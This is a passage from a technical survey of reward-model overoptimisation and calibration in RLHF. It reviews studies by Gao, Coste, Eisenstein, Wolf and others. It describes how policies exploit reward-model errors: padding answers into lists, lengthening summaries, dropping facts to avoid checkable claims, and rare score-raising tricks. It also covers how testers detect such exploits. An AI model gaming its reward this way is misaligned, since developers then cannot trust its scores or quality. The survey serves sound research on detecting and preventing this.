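| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 86% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 84% |

The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which equals the model's average confidence in the summary it scored higher if it was overconfident in every bin. On that assumption, translating the summaries lowered accuracy by 6.6 points but confidence by only about one point. Translating the posts lowered confidence more than it lowered accuracy. Because the model was already overconfident, its calibration improved even though its accuracy fell.

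To vary the size of the shift, LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words in the summaries at random, raising the probability in steps. When they changed few words, accuracy fell faster than confidence, and calibration was at its worst. When they changed many, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original English. The translations behaved like summaries with about 15 per cent of the words changed.

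A lightly damaged summary probably keeps most of the features that the model associates with good and bad summaries, so the score gaps stay large even where the damage has made them wrong. LeVine and colleagues suggest something similar for the translations, since the model's multilingual pre-training may lead it to treat French much like English. Two strings of random words differ in little that the model has learned to use. If it predicts about 50 per cent for such a pair and is right about half the time, its ECE is close to zero because its confidence matches its accuracy, as with the coin flip. A model can therefore be well calibrated under extreme shift without being able to tell which response is better.

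Replacing the posts with random words lowered accuracy less than LeVine and colleagues expected. The model's scores seem to depend largely on the summary alone, so a policy that wrote fluent summaries of events that aren't in the post might still score well.

The experiment covers one model and one task, and LeVine and colleagues say that scrambled words may not represent any real shift. They also doubt that the labels still hold for heavily scrambled text, so some of the lost accuracy may come from invalid labels rather than model errors. More importantly, nobody chose these changes because they raised the score, whereas policy training favors changes that raise it.

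The difference matters for the warning signal that LeVine and colleagues propose, called the energy score. For a pair of responses A and B it is

$$-\log\big(e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}\big)$$

and a high value is supposed to mean that the pair is unlike the training data. For translated summaries, the signal ranked a translated pair above an ordinary one 73 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. But the energy falls whenever both scores rise. A policy trained to raise its scores would make its responses look more familiar by this measure, however strange they became. The energy also depends on the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores.

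### A reward model in place of the annotators

To study responses that training has pushed towards high scores, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as a simulated judge. They called it the gold reward model, and the smaller reward models trained on its labels proxies. The experiment ran as follows:

1. A GPT-3 policy that had already learned from human demonstrations wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts.
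2. The gold reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project, scored every response. In each pair, the response with the higher score counted as preferred.
3. Gao and colleagues trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons, and kept another 10,000 for testing.
4. They optimised against each proxy, either by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning. The gold score played no part in this step.
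5. They scored the resulting responses with both the proxy and the gold reward model.

The labels in step 2 always favour the response with the higher gold score, whether it leads by 0.01 or by 3, so a proxy fitted to them gives probabilities that do not match the gold model's. Gao and colleagues corrected this after the experiments with temperature scaling, rescaling each proxy's scores to minimise log loss against the gold probabilities. They also shifted the scores so that the starting policy's average score was zero on both models.

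### How the gold score rises and falls

In these experiments the proxy score kept rising as optimisation went on, while the gold score typically rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with one formula for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

Doubling a small change to a policy roughly quadruples its KL divergence, so taking the square root makes *d* closer to an ordinary distance. The coefficient α sets how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β sets how strongly that improvement shrinks as *d* grows. Each method has its own α and β.

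The best point to stop optimizing is where the slope of the gold score is zero. For best-of-n sampling, this is at *d* = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β. For reinforcement learning, it is at *d* = exp(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when *d* = 2.5, which is a divergence of 6.25 nats and takes about 1,400 draws. With 60,000 draws, the score falls only to about 1.16.

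Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, then tested it with up to 60,000. It fit the new results, which is better evidence than fitting the data used to choose it. The reinforcement learning formula is less certain because its slope is infinite at zero, so it cannot be right for very small changes. Neither formula describes the proxy score well.

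Larger proxies allowed higher gold scores, and α and β changed smoothly with size, although α for reinforcement learning barely changed. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, the proxies' held-out loss was hardly better than guessing. Training on 8,000 different comparisons raised the gold score substantially, whereas training four times on the same 2,000 left it unchanged.

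A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started better, but the gold scores of both peaked at nearly the same divergence. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes. They also found that adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, so it worked like stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

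As in OpenAI's summarisation project, reinforcement learning needed a larger divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same quality. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of against the divergence.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the basic design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies based on language models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Its formula, which also includes the amount of preference data used to train the proxy, explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results. The formula held up with noisy labels, and with both best-of-n sampling and a method that reweights the policy's responses towards higher scores. Overoptimisation is therefore not limited to GPT-3, and it seems to depend on the amount of data in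 a fairly regular way, at least when a model is the judge.

### How much of a high score is real

Part of the gap between proxy and gold scores would appear even if the responses stayed familiar to the reward model. Suppose again that a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If an answer scores 3 points above average, the best estimate is that 1.5 points are quality and 1.5 are error.

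Gao and colleagues prove the general version. For quality *X* and error *Z* that are independent and normally distributed with mean zero,

$$\mathbb E[X\mid X+Z=c]=c\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

In the example, the answer that the reward model scores highest out of 16 beats the average by about 2.5 points on the model's scale but by only 1.25 in quality. With 1,000 answers, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. Choosing from more answers therefore increases both the overestimate and the quality of the chosen answer.

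Under the same assumptions, the reward model's accuracy determines how much of the lead is real. If the model ranks two random answers correctly with probability *a*, the real share is sin²(π(*a* − ½)). This share is 21 per cent at 65 per cent accuracy, half at 75 per cent and 79 per cent at 85 per cent. Accuracy here means agreement with true quality, so measuring it against annotators who make mistakes will understate it.

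Selection error is easy to correct while the policy stays the same. Halving every score in the example would make the predicted leads right on average without changing which answer scores highest. But if errors are larger among a new policy's answers, the same correction will be too small.

Selection error of this kind also can't explain why the gold score falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have a different distribution or that there must be another cause, and they attribute the fall mostly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. A rare exploit can start such a decline. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a trick that raises its proxy score by 10 points but makes the answer worse. The chance of drawing at least one such answer is only 1.6 per cent in 16 draws but 63 per cent in a thousand, and once drawn, it is almost always selected.

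### Reward models that pass the same test

Developers could avoid most of this work if held-out loss measured how well a reward model withstands optimisation. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with equal held-out loss would be equally robust, whatever their model size and training data. They compared the losses with gold scores after best-of-1,000 sampling and describe the results as weak support for this idea.

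Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found a counterexample in an open-source version of the experiment. They trained five 44-million-parameter proxies on the same data, varying only the random seed, which changed the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. The five held-out losses were close, and the small differences between them did not predict which proxies could be overoptimised. Under best-of-n sampling, the proxy with the highest loss was not overoptimised, while others with lower losses were.

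The result comes from only five models, and it does not contradict the trend seen by Gao and colleagues, who compared proxies that varied widely in size, amount of training data and loss. A large difference in held-out loss can be informative even if a small one is useless for choosing between nearly identical models.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran a larger test with real human comparisons. At each of three model sizes, they pre-trained a language model five times with different random seeds, then trained five reward models for each task from each copy. Held-out accuracy hardly varied among the 25 reward models of the same size for the same task. For summaries, the models with 3 billion parameters averaged 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

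Eisenstein and colleagues then let each reward model pick the best of *n* summaries and had the others score its choice:

| Average score of the chosen summary, from | 1 draw | 16 draws | 64 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model that chose it | 0.67 | 2.45 | 2.88 |
| Models with the same pre-training | 0.67 | 2.26 | 2.63 |
| Models with different pre-training | 0.67 | 2.02 | 2.35 |

When one reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, models with different pre-training measured only 76 per cent of the gain that the first model did. Two such models chose the same summary only 26 per cent of the time, which is well above chance but surprisingly low for models that look interchangeable on held-out pairs. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

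Small differences in held-out accuracy could also hide large differences in the final policy. For conversations with an assistant, Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against reward models of each size, with progressively weaker KL penalties. A still larger reward model then scored the results:

| KL penalty coefficient | 220 million parameters | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
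| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.48 | 1.59 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.83 | 2.02 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 1.51 | 2.32 |
| Held-out accuracy | 66.7% | 68.5% | 69.2% |

Held-out accuracy differs by only 2.5 points across the table. Under a strong penalty, the three policies' scores are nearly as close, but at the weakest penalty shown, one policy has collapsed and another is still improving. How useful a given accuracy is therefore depends on how hard the developer intends to optimise. The scores may be slightly biased towards the larger reward models, because the model that judged the policies came from the same family and was trained on the same comparisons.

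### When several reward models share an error

Because reward models can disagree, an obvious remedy for overoptimisation is to train several and distrust a response when their scores differ. Coste and colleagues tried this with groups of five, using either the lowest score or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Both methods eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 draws, even after the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels. In reinforcement learning, both methods also needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and the policy improved noticeably less.

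Eisenstein and colleagues had less encouraging results with human comparisons. Groups of reward models did better than single ones, particularly when each member was pre-trained separately, but policies still exploited errors that every member made. Lists made up about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected assistant responses in the human comparisons, but roughly half of the policy's responses after reinforcement learning against the average of five models. Summaries doubled in length when the group rewarded quality. When it rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that can be wrong.

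All the ensemble members were trained on the same comparisons, and their scores extrapolated in the same direction. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that a response is good when that response is unlike anything in the training data.

The same problem affects a test that Anthropic ran alongside its crowdworker comparison of policy snapshots. Anthropic split its preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. It then trained policies against one reward model and scored their responses with the other. The test needs no new labels, but each reward model learns from half as much data, which lowers held-out accuracy by about one point according to Anthropic's fitted formula.

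Anthropic used one reward model to train policies with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, then scored the policies with both that model and a second one that had not guided the training. The two scores agreed closely early in training but later diverged, with the second model giving the lower score. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

A gap between the two scores is good evidence of overoptimisation, but a small gap is much weaker evidence of its absence. Suppose again that quality and error each have a variance of 1, but that half of the error variance is common to both reward models. If training against the first model raises its average score by 4 points through selection alone, the second model's score rises by 3 and true quality by only 2. The gap between the scores is then 1 point, which is half of the first model's 2-point overestimate.

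Anthropic acknowledged that the two models might fail in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues add that both had learned from the same pre-training data, which makes shared errors more likely. In their best-of-64 experiment, the measured gap was less than half as large with judges that shared the choosing model's pre-training as with judges that didn't. They also found more overoptimisation in their trained policies when the judge was a general language model that had never seen the preference data than when it was their own large reward model. A developer who runs the split-half test should therefore use different pre-trained models for the two halves, and ideally different annotators as well.

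### Retraining on the newest responses

Simulated judges make it possible to repeat the whole cycle of labelling, retraining and optimisation, which would cost a great deal with people. Gao and colleagues did not run this experiment, but they worked out what their formula implies. Suppose a developer covers the distance *d* in *k* equal stages and retrains the reward model before each one. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

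$$k\cdot\frac dk\Big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\Big)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k$$

Retraining therefore adds β*d* log *k*. Going from one stage to two adds 0.69β*d*, the third stage adds 0.41β*d*, and the fourth adds 0.29β*d*. Retraining does not remove the selection error already in α, because newer responses do not by themselves reduce a reward model's random errors.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy and proxies of 70 or 160 million parameters. In each round, the latest policy wrote new pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled them. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. The first round's policy had negative gold scores at divergences above about 200 nats. The later policies' gold scores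 stayed positive when each round restarted training from the original policy.

Training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. By the fourth round, this method also uses four times as much data, so its advantage over a single round does not come only from fresher responses. Wolf and colleagues also tested two versions that kept the amount of data constant, one using only the newest comparisons and the other sampling from every round. Both clearly beat the first round, so fresh responses help even without more data.

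Gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. The flattening resembles the logarithm in Gao and colleagues' formula but is not a proper test of it, because the formula describes a policy that continues from where the last stage ended, and Wolf and colleagues got their best results by returning to the original policy each time. When they continued from the latest policy instead, it often failed to recover from overoptimisation in earlier rounds, even with a better reward model, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

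Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. In every round, the distributions drifted apart again at high divergences, even when the average scores looked close. Testers who repeat the experiment should look at the highest-scoring responses separately, because those have the most influence on training.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses much larger models. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro plays the human judge for a policy with 9 billion parameters. The paper compares a reward model trained once on the original policy's responses with others retrained periodically or updated after every 64 comparisons. The full method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons collected during training to match the results of 200,000 collected in advance. But it also uses the reward model's uncertainty to choose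 which pairs to label, so the tenfold reduction does not measure the effect of fresh data alone. The paper's claim of a thousandfold reduction at a million comparisons is an extrapolation.

Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online methods improve for a while and then deteriorate sharply, even though the reward model is constantly updated with new labels. They fixed this by adding a small positive constant to the signal that trains the policy, without changing how the reward model learns. A gold score can therefore fall for reasons other than a bad reward model, so a tester should measure the reward model's accuracy on the new responses before concluding that it caused the fall.

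### Does a simulated judge resemble people?

Asghari and colleagues argue that a judge much larger than the policy makes choices more complex than the policy can represent, as people presumably do, so results are more likely to carry over to human judges. The argument is reasonable in that a proxy trained on such a judge's labels has something difficult to learn. But the judge is still a language model trained on human comparisons, and it may share errors with the proxy that no person would make. Gao and colleagues list such correlated errors as a reason their results might not transfer.

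Simulated judges are also more consistent than people. Each gives every response a single score, so its preferences cannot be circular, and a Bradley–Terry reward model has the right form by construction. The studies differ in how they simulate disagreement. Gao and colleagues' labels include none, while Coste and colleagues flip a quarter of their labels regardless of how close the pair is. Asghari and colleagues draw each choice from the judge's predicted probability, so most disagreement falls on close pairs. This seems closest to how people behave, and makes their design the best of the three for studying calibration.

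More worryingly, the gold model may itself be wrong about the responses that optimisation produces. Gao and colleagues publish one example, in which they used a 12-million-parameter proxy to choose among a policy's answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Draws | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
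| 3,000 | A description of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold model correctly marks down the tornado. But it also scores the pothole above the sponge, which almost anyone would recognise as the intended answer, so the experiment counts choosing the pothole over the sponge as an improvement. One riddle cannot show how common such mistakes are, but when the proxy and the gold model overrate the same answers, overoptimisation looks milder than it would to a person. It can also look worse than it would to a person if the gold model marks down an unusual response that people would like.

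In OpenAI's summarisation project, people's ratings also rose with light optimisation and fell with heavy optimisation, which supports the general shape of the simulated curves. This evidence does not justify applying the simulation's numbers to human judges, such as the divergence at which quality peaks, because these depend on which errors the simulated judge and the reward model happen to share. Rankings of methods within one simulation are probably more reliable than the absolute scores, though a method that exploits the judge's errors would still look better than it is. Experimenters could check for this at modest cost by asking people to label a few hundred of the pairs on which the reward model and the simulated judge disagree most, and a few hundred of the optimised responses that both score highly.

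## Measuring a reward model on a policy's own answers during training

A simulated judge can label any number of responses, but it may make the same mistakes as the reward model. For some tasks, exact labels are easy to get. A competition mathematics problem has a known final answer, and a coding task can come with tests, so a script can label every response the policy writes during training. If the reward model scores the same responses, a tester can compare its scores with the labels throughout the run.

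Agnihotri and Kapoor did this in all their training runs. The script's marks were logged in every run, but they affected what the policy learned only in runs that used the answer key for all or part of the reward. Each step added 256 answers, eight per problem, each with both a score and a mark.

### Reading the log

The simplest check is to subtract the share of correct answers from the average reward. If this difference keeps rising, the policy is probably finding answers that the reward model overrates. There can still be a problem when the difference is near zero, because the reward model may overrate wrong answers and underrate right ones by the same amount. The tester therefore also needs the ECE and a measure of ranking.

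A single training step gives too noisy an estimate of the reward model's bias to be useful. At a Brier score of 0.077, the reward typically differs from the 0 or 1 mark by about 0.28, so the mean difference over 256 independent answers has a standard error of 0.017. If errors on the same problem have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error rises to 0.03. Pooling ten steps reduces it to about 0.01, which is precise enough to detect a bias of a few percentage points.

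Grading with an answer key also makes the Brier score easier to interpret, because annotator disagreement doesn't contribute to it and a perfect scorer would reach zero. But the key covers only the final answer, not the reasoning, so a lucky guess counts as correct. An answer also counts as wrong if the policy runs out of tokens before finishing. Unfinished answers are easy for a judge to identify, so including them makes its ranking look better than it would on finished answers alone.

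### A frozen judge over 100 steps

Agnihotri and Kapoor tested a judge that is a language model with about 26 billion parameters and an added output layer. It takes a problem and a response and outputs a probability that the final answer is correct, without generating any text. They asked the question with the two options in both orders and averaged the results, because judges often favour an option for its position.

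They then fitted Platt scaling on 1,024 answers to mathematics problems by four other models: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Next, they froze the judge and used its probabilities to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. For comparison, they trained another copy of Qwen3-1.7B with a softmax judge, which was built on the same language model as the first judge and used the same prompt and calibration data. The softmax judge takes its probabilities from the model's ordinary next-token predictions for the letters of the two options.

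| Measured on 25,600 answers per run | Judge with added layer | Softmax judge |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| Chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Average reward minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Only correct answer of eight ranked first | 59.3% | 52.3% |

Both judges' predictions were too low on average. If the first judge's were too low by 0.05, underestimates account for about 0.062 of its ECE of 0.074 and overestimates for the other 0.012. Its average error stayed roughly constant for all 100 steps, so there was no sign that the policy was learning to exploit it.

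The policy's answers to held-out problems grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens on average. They also grew to 1,049 tokens in the run that used the answer key as the reward, so the added length was probably useful rather than a sign that the judge scored longer answers higher. Such a run is worth including because a change that also develops under the true reward is unlikely to be an exploit.

The high figures for right against wrong answers compare answers to different problems, so a judge could score well by giving lower rewards on hard problems, even if it could not rank two answers to the same problem. The last row of the table matters more because the policy learns only from differences within each group of eight answers. When just one answer in a group was correct, the better judge still gave a wrong answer the highest reward about two times in five. A random choice would have been wrong 87.5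 per cent of the time.

The two judges saw the same problems in the same order, but each scored answers from the policy it was training, so the comparison between them is slightly confounded. Scoring both sets of answers with both judges would remove this confound.

Better calibration also brought little measurable benefit to the policy. Accuracy on 500 held-out problems rose from 72.2 per cent to 76.8 per cent with the better-calibrated judge and to 75.5 per cent with the softmax judge, and the 1.3-point gap between the judges is within the noise. One reason for the small benefit is that the algorithm subtracts each group's average reward, which cancels an underestimate common to all eight answers. Another is that in 57 per cent of the groups the answers were all right or all wrong, and there neither judge's rewards could help the policy much.

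### Why the calibration failed on hard problems

The judge was overconfident on hard problems in a separate run of 50 steps, which used only the 1,758 problems that the policy had answered correctly at most three times in eight. It gave the answers an average probability of 0.28, but 17 per cent were correct. The ECE was 0.11, equal to the gap between those two figures, so all of the error came from overestimates. The same judge with the same calibration had been too cautious in the longer run.

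A change in the share of correct answers can change how often the answers a judge approves are right, even if the judge's ability stays the same. Suppose a judge approves 80 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones. If 360 of 1,000 answers are right, it approves 288 right answers and 128 wrong ones, so 69 per cent of the answers it approves are right. If only 170 are right, it approves 136 right answers and 166 wrong ones, and the figure falls to 45 per cent.

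The general rule comes from Bayes' theorem. Let *c* be the share of correct answers, and let $f_{\text{right}}(s)$ and $f_{\text{wrong}}(s)$ be how common a score *s* is among right and wrong answers. Then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{right}\mid s)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid s)}=\log\frac{f_{\text{right}}(s)}{f_{\text{wrong}}(s)}+\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Platt scaling fits the sum of the two terms on the right, so the calibration depends on the share of correct answers in the fitting data, which was 36 per cent for the 1,024 answers used here. If that share falls to 17 per cent, the last term falls by 1.01. A stated probability of 0.50 should then be 0.27, and one of 0.90 should be 0.77.

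This change alone could explain nearly all the overconfidence. On the hard problems, the judge scored a right answer above a wrong one 89 per cent of the time. If its log odds are normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong answers, we can calculate the effect of the change on a judge with that ability. If it is calibrated where 36 per cent of answers are right, it would give an average probability of 0.27 where 17 per cent are right. Agnihotri and Kapoor observed 0.28. They also found that the judge approved 9 to 10 per cent of wrong answers throughout training, which suggests that the policy was not learning to fool it.

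The same rule predicts that the reward model will be too cautious when more than 36 per cent of the answers are right. That was presumably the case in the longer training run, since the policy could already solve 72 per cent of the held-out problems before training.

Errors of this kind are easy to correct by labelling some current answers and refitting only the offset in Platt scaling. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest using about a hundred labelled hard answers, though they had not yet trained a policy with the result. With 100 independent answers, an estimated share of 17 per cent has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The tester has to repeat the correction as the policy improves, because the share of correct answers changes.

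Preference pairs have no offset to refit, but a similar problem arises when the two responses in a pair become close in quality more or less often. A temperature fitted before the change can then be too low or too high.

### Applying one calibration to other subjects

Agnihotri and Kapoor also applied the calibration fitted on mathematics to four other kinds of task, using 1,024 answers for each. This test involved no training, so it isolates the effect of changing the subject. The table shows the ECE before and after the calibration:

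| Task | Correct answers | Judge with added layer: before | After | Softmax judge: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (used for the fit) | 36% | 0.084 | 0.048 | 0.133 | 0.062 |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 48% | 0.096 | 0.074 | 0.094 | 0.115 |
| Instructions with exact constraints (IFEval) | 50% | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.199 | 0.300 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 39% | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
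| Code (MBPP+) | 60% | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.211 | 0.233 |

Fitting on mathematics more than halved the softmax judge's calibration error on that subject but increased it on every other task. A tester who checked only mathematics would have expected an improvement everywhere.

The judge's high scores on code were overconfident, and the share of correct answers can't explain why. Before any calibration, only 74 per cent of the code answers it scored above 0.9 were correct, even though a larger share of answers were correct on code than in the fitting data, which should have made the judge too cautious. Agnihotri and Kapoor think that a model reading code without running it cannot notice the unusual inputs on which a hidden test fails. Recalibration could not give the judge this missing information, but recalibrating on 100 labelled code answers did lower the ECE from 0.142 to 0.090.

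### How far the result extends

Agnihotri and Kapoor say they know of no earlier work that measured a reward's calibration on a policy's own samples during reinforcement learning. Their result needs independent replication because it comes from a preprint by FuturixAI, which built the judge, and includes only one training run per reward. A run of 100 steps may also be too short to expose the judge's weaknesses. In the simulated experiments, the proxy and gold scores often diverged only after much more optimisation.

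The judge was also about 15 times as large as the policy. A policy closer to the judge in ability may write wrong answers that the judge cannot recognise as wrong. An answer key checks only correctness, so it can't detect a reward model that favours flattery or needless headings, and these faults are most likely to matter on tasks that have no key. A developer who trains on both kinds of task can still use the checkable ones as an early warning, but good results on them don't show that the reward model's scores are reliable on the rest.

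### Reweighting old human labels

For tasks without an answer key, testers can try to reuse old preference pairs. A pair that the new policy would be more likely to write should count for more, and one that it would hardly ever write should count for less. This is importance weighting. If the old policy $\pi_0$ wrote both responses independently, the estimated loss on pairs from the new policy $\pi$ is

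$$\hat L_{\text{new}}=\frac1n\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi(A_i\mid x_i)\,\pi(B_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(A_i\mid x_i)\,\pi_0(B_i\mid x_i)}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the reward model's loss on pair *i*. It can be the log loss, the Brier score, or simply 1 for a wrong ranking and 0 for a right one. The annotators don't appear in the weight because their probability of preferring A to B is the same whichever policy wrote the pair, and it cancels.

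Suppose the old policy wrote long and short answers equally often, while the new one writes long answers nine times in ten. A long answer gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and a short one 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so a pair of long answers gets a weight of 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24. If the reward model ranks 55 per cent of those pairs correctly and 80 per cent of all others, its accuracy on the old pairs is 74 per cent. Weighting the same pairs gives an estimate of 60 per cent for the new policy, without any new labels.

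The price is precision, because a few pairs now determine most of the result. The effective sample size measures how much is lost:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If the losses are independent and have the same variance, a weighted average over *n* pairs is as precise as an ordinary average over $n_{\text{eff}}$ pairs. The weighted average here divides by the sum of the weights rather than by *n*. When all the weights are equal, $n_{\text{eff}}$ equals *n*. In the example, the weighted average over 1,000 pairs is about as precise as an ordinary average over 370.

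### Why the weights fail on long responses

A pair's weight depends on the probability of every token in both responses, so small differences between the policies compound. If the new policy makes each token of a 100-token response 1.05 times as probable as the old policy did, the ratio for the response is 1.05 to the power of 100, or about 131. If the other response has the same ratio, the pair has a weight of about 17,000. If one pair in 1,000 has this weight and the rest have weights of 1, the effective sample size falls from 1,000 to 1.1.

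The ratios usually go up for some tokens and down for others, so they partly cancel, which helps when responses are short. If the logarithm of the ratio varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.05, then 1,000 pairs of 100-token responses have an effective sample size of about 610 pairs. With 1,000 tokens per response, the effective sample size is only 7 pairs.

There is a simple link to the KL divergence. When the logarithm of each response's ratio is normally distributed, the effective share of the pairs is

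$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n}\approx e^{-4\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

At a divergence of 0.05 nats, 1,000 pairs are equivalent to about 820, but at 1 nat they are equivalent to 18. The final policies in OpenAI's summarisation project had moved 14 and 18 nats from their starting point, and no human dataset could be large enough to make up for divergences of that size.

The effective sample size can also be high when the estimate is useless. If the new policy mostly writes pages that the old one almost never wrote, the old data may contain no such pages. The observed weights are then all similar, so the effective sample size stays high despite the missing pages. The average weight is a better check. It should be close to 1, but if the old pairs miss 90 per cent of what the new policy writes, it will be about 0.1.

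Importance weighting is therefore most useful between neighbouring snapshots, when annotators have recently labelled pairs from the earlier one. For larger changes, the tester can instead weight by a few broad features, such as length and format, as in the example above. This keeps the weights moderate, but the estimate is right only if the reward model is as accurate on the new policy's long answers as on the old policy's, and likewise for each other group of answers. The estimate would miss a new kind of error within a group.

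### Refitting a reward model with flattened weights

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use importance weights to retrain the reward model rather than to test it. A reward model with limited capacity cannot be accurate everywhere, so it fits best where its training pairs are most common. Weighting the pairs towards the current policy should shift that accuracy towards the responses that policy now produces. They give an error bound for this method, but it grows in proportion to the largest weight.

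In the main experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, the starting policy generates about 278,000 pairs, which are labeled by a large reward model instead of people. The policy trains on 100,000 samples against an ordinary reward model. The researchers then compute weights for the original pairs, refit the reward model with those weights, and continue training the policy. They also change the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy rather than the first one.

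With standard training, summaries from a policy with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries in 62.9 per cent of comparisons, as judged by the labelling model. One refit raised this to 71.4 per cent and a second to 73.6, averaged over three runs. Refitting also beat standard training for larger policies and for short chatbot answers. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, the win rate rose from 57.0 to 70.4 per cent after two refits.

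It is less clear that the weights caused the gains. To control the weights, Ackermann and colleagues raise each one to the power of 0.001. This turns the weight of 17,000 into 1.01, and a further adjustment brings it even closer to 1, so the refitted reward model learns from almost equally weighted pairs. They say the exponent roughly averages the ratio over a response's 106 tokens, but that would require an exponent about ten times as large.

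Their own ablation, with one run per method, points the same way:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 59.6% |
| Standard training with the new KL penalty | 67.5% |
| New penalty and one weighted refit | 68.6% |
| New penalty and two weighted refits | 71.7% |

The new penalty alone accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. None of these comparisons includes a reward model refitted with all weights set to 1, so the other 4.2 points could come from refitting rather than from weighting.

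Ackermann and colleagues measure the reward model's accuracy on the current policy's samples only in a toy problem, where they use the full weights, a response is a point in a plane, and the reward model has four hidden units. Accuracy falls quickly as the policy moves and recovers near the policy after each refit. For language models, they report win rates and scores from the labelling model, which do not show whether the refitted reward model ranks new responses more accurately. A tester could not estimate the loss on those responses with the flattened weights either, because the weighted average would be nearly the same as the ordinary average over the old pairs.

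The method also requires the probability that the original policy assigned to each training response. Developers who combine preference data from many sources often do not know which model wrote each response, or cannot obtain that model's probabilities.

### Making old and new responses look alike

Another approach uses the new responses without labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) proposes DIAL, in which the reward model learns from labelled pairs while a second small network, the critic, is trained to distinguish old responses from new ones using the reward model's internal representations. Training also changes those representations to make this harder. If the critic can no longer separate old responses from new ones, preferences learned on the old ones may carry over.

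This works reasonably well for differences in language or style. DIAL raised the average accuracy of a reward model trained on English answers from Reddit from 62.1 to 66.1 per cent on Korean, Thai and Chinese translations. For a model trained on formally rewritten posts, it raised accuracy on the informal originals from 67.1 to 70.3 per cent.

A policy in training is a harder case, because its answers should be getting better. Suppose 40 per cent of the old answers were good and 70 per cent of the new ones are. If matching gives the two sets exactly the same distribution of representations, they also have the same distribution of scores, so the scores can no longer reflect the improvement. The share of good answers also changed on the hard mathematics problems. DIAL limits this effect by giving the matching term a small weight. Wu and Choudhury warn that the matching can also pair up the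 wrong features as a shortcut.

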